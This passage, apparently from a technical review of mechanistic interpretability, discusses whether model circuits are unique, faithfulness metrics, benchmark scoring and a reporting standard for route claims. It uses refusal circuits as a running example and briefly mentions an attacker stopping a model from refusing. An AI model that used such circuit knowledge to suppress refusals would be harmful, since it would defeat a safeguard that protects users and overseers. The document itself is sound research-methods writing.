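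XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit needs to get very little right to pass. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also count the same formula in two groups of neurons as two conflicting explanations, which some readers may find too strict. But the two XOR formulas describe different intermediate steps, and interchange interventions could not distinguish between them.

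The network determines every path-specific effect, so these explanations differ only in which effects they include and how they describe them.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. For a refusal route, predicting the effect of one patch doesn't require a unique explanation, but guaranteeing that the model can't refuse, or that an attacker can't stop it from refusing, requires knowing about the alternatives.

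### Looking for alternatives in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for a second circuit that differs from the first. Chen and colleagues did this in GPT-2 by adding a penalty for reusing connections. They found two circuits for the names task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero, although they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in the two circuits. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections had appeared in every circuit, compared with 20 connections when there was no penalty.

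The experiments by Chen and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that several mechanisms are active at once when the model runs normally. They ran each circuit with zeros in place of the rest of the network, a state that no prompt produces. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections were still there. If the circuits were independent alternatives, the second should have kept the model working. Either those 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the remaining parts of the network interfere with the second circuit.

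Yavuz tested for alternatives within a group of neurons small enough to search exhaustively. The questions required two steps. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" has the intermediate answer Simba and the final answer Scar. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz copied the values of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step ("Who is the main character?"). The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, which never happened with random groups of 12 neurons.

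Yavuz then patched all 4,096 subsets of each group. Patching between one and eight neurons was enough to change the answer in the 28 cases, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model weakly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is tentative. When a model is close to changing its answer, a small effect is enough to change it, and many different subsets can have that effect. Whether a group appears unique therefore depends partly on the prompt.

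The selected neurons had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased the question, but much weaker effects on other two-step questions. Similarly, measuring a route's effect on letters to landlords may reveal little about its effect on requests for malware.

### When different circuits describe the same computation

One reply to these results is that two circuits can have different connections and still compute the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It uses a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency ranges and a mixed condition. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

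In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different frequency ranges shared 37% of their combined connections on average. That looks like evidence of separate mechanisms for common and rare words, but circuits from repeated searches within one range shared only 39%. Three further tests suggested that the differences didn't matter:

- Adding the connections found in only one condition to the connections common to all five improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own.
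- In the four larger models, connections found in at least three conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.
- When the researchers swapped internal activations between frequency ranges in those models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The tests correctly detected two mechanisms in these models, so they can find a difference when one exists.

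The reply seems right for this copying task, but it doesn't address the XOR result, where two different formulas passed the same test. It also doesn't settle how to interpret what Chen and colleagues found, because low overlap could come from one computation or two. Transfer tests like these would give better evidence. Sun and Toneva take another approach, proving that similarity between models' internal representations can indicate whether their interpretations are equivalent.

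Alternative circuits also cast more doubt on a detailed claim than on a general one. If two circuits carry harmful intent to the refusal feature through different attention heads, both are consistent with the claim that H affects Y through R. They conflict only on a more specific claim, such as that head 12.4 carries the signal.

### Testing for a named algorithm

To show that a model uses a particular algorithm, researchers have to find the algorithm's variables inside the model. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a test for the "carry the one" method of addition. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry, but 30 + 47 does not. If some set of features stores the carry, copying their values from the model's run on the second sum into its run on the first should make it answer 32 instead of 42.

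The best candidate in Llama-3.1-8B gave the predicted answer 66% of the time, and the results for Gemma-2-2B were no better than chance. Results were much clearer on the benchmark's multiple-choice task, where a variable for the position of the correct option predicted the patched output at least 93% of the time in the best layer of each of three models.

The model may have a carry variable even if the score is low, since the tests covered only two token positions and a few ways of defining features. A rival algorithm could also explain a high score, as the two XOR formulas show. The score supports a particular algorithm best when researchers have tested plausible rivals in the same way and found that they fit worse.

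### What a faithfulness score measures

Papers about circuits usually report faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is patched or removed. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between two answers' scores, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything removed. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone produces the same difference as the full model.

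If "removed" connections carry values from the benign prompt, this formula is the path-specific effect of all the routes inside the circuit, measured against the benign background, divided by the total effect. Faithfulness is therefore evidence about sufficiency. It doesn't show whether the model needs the circuit, whether another circuit would score as well, or what the circuit computes.

The score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. When Chen and colleagues ran automated circuit discovery on GPT-2, the circuits had 353 connections on average with replacement values from source prompts, and 2,195 with zeros at the same threshold. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that adding the connections unique to one condition raised accuracy by 45 percentage points with source values but by only 0.1 with zeros, because the circuit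 barely worked with zeros.

Results can depend even more on whether a study keeps every connection that leaves a selected component, including connections the search rejected. Many studies do. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, keeping them all raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A claim about a route requires keeping only the connections the search selected, because the extra ones open other routes.

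Sampling prompts adds further uncertainty. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly drew new sets of prompts from the same data and searched for a circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, two circuits shared 56% of their combined connections on average. Changing the search settings sometimes reduced the overlap with a typical circuit below 10%.

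Some of this variation comes from the model and some from the method. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection varied between prompts by about half its average size. Gradient approximations often made the variation larger than the average. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-uniqueness. More prompts would reduce sampling error, but they would not help researchers choose between explanations that fit every prompt equally well.

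### What the benchmark rewards

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables such as the carry. The circuit track measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and gives two scores. The performance score averages faithfulness over the sizes, so higher is better. The distance score averages how far faithfulness is from 1, so 0 is best.

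A high performance score can mean that a circuit behaves unlike the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that a combination of four search methods scored 2.43 on the benchmark's names task in GPT-2 Small. Its circuits therefore favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model does, presumably because they left out components that work against that name. Such circuits are useful for finding what helps a behaviour, but an account of the model's normal behaviour must include the opposing components, so the distance score is the better guide to it.

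Another team recalculated each connection's effect on resampled data and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign. The team also changed how it selected connections, and the combined approach gave distance scores between 0.01 and 0.04 on the names task in four models. It was less reliable elsewhere, scoring 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where a simpler method scored 0.09.

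The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. Patching each connection exactly scored 0.28 at ranking the circuit's connections, where 1 is perfect. A random ranking scored 0.44, and a gradient approximation scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching used too few examples, because it is slow, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. Yet exact patching had the best distance score on the names task in GPT-2 Small. Accurate estimates of individual effects don't guarantee a good circuit, and a method that does well on one test may do poorly on another.

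Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks assume there is only one correct circuit, whether they compare circuits with a known one or reward the smallest. The objection is fair if someone treats the winning circuit as the model's only mechanism. It is weaker against the benchmark's stated purpose of comparing search methods, because one method can be better than another at finding one of many good circuits.

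### A reporting standard for single routes

A paper that makes a claim about a route should give readers enough information to repeat the patched runs and see which of the five claims the results support.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Graph | Every node, with its layer and token position, and the components that each arrow stands for |
| Base and source prompts | How the researchers matched and selected the pairs, and the model's unpatched output on both prompts |
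| Components held and recomputed | For each run, which components keep stored values, which run supplied those values and which components respond freely |
| Direction | The effect of switching the route on against the base background and of switching it off against the source background |
| Interaction | The difference between those two effects, on a stated scale such as log-probability |
| Uncertainty | The spread across prompt pairs, an interval from resampling them, and results for random directions and for source prompts that lack the relevant difference |
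| Claim | Which of the five claims the paper makes, and which alternative routes or algorithms the researchers tested |

If a search selected the route, researchers should also repeat the search on resampled prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 repetitions and an average overlap above 80% before calling a circuit stable.

In the multiplication example, switching on the target route, X→H→R→Y, adds 0 to Y on the benign request. Switching it off on the harmful request lowers Y from 2 to 1, so the interaction is 1. A paper could claim that the route has an effect and that, with the other routes intact, half of the preference for refusing the harmful request depends on it, but not that the route is sufficient.
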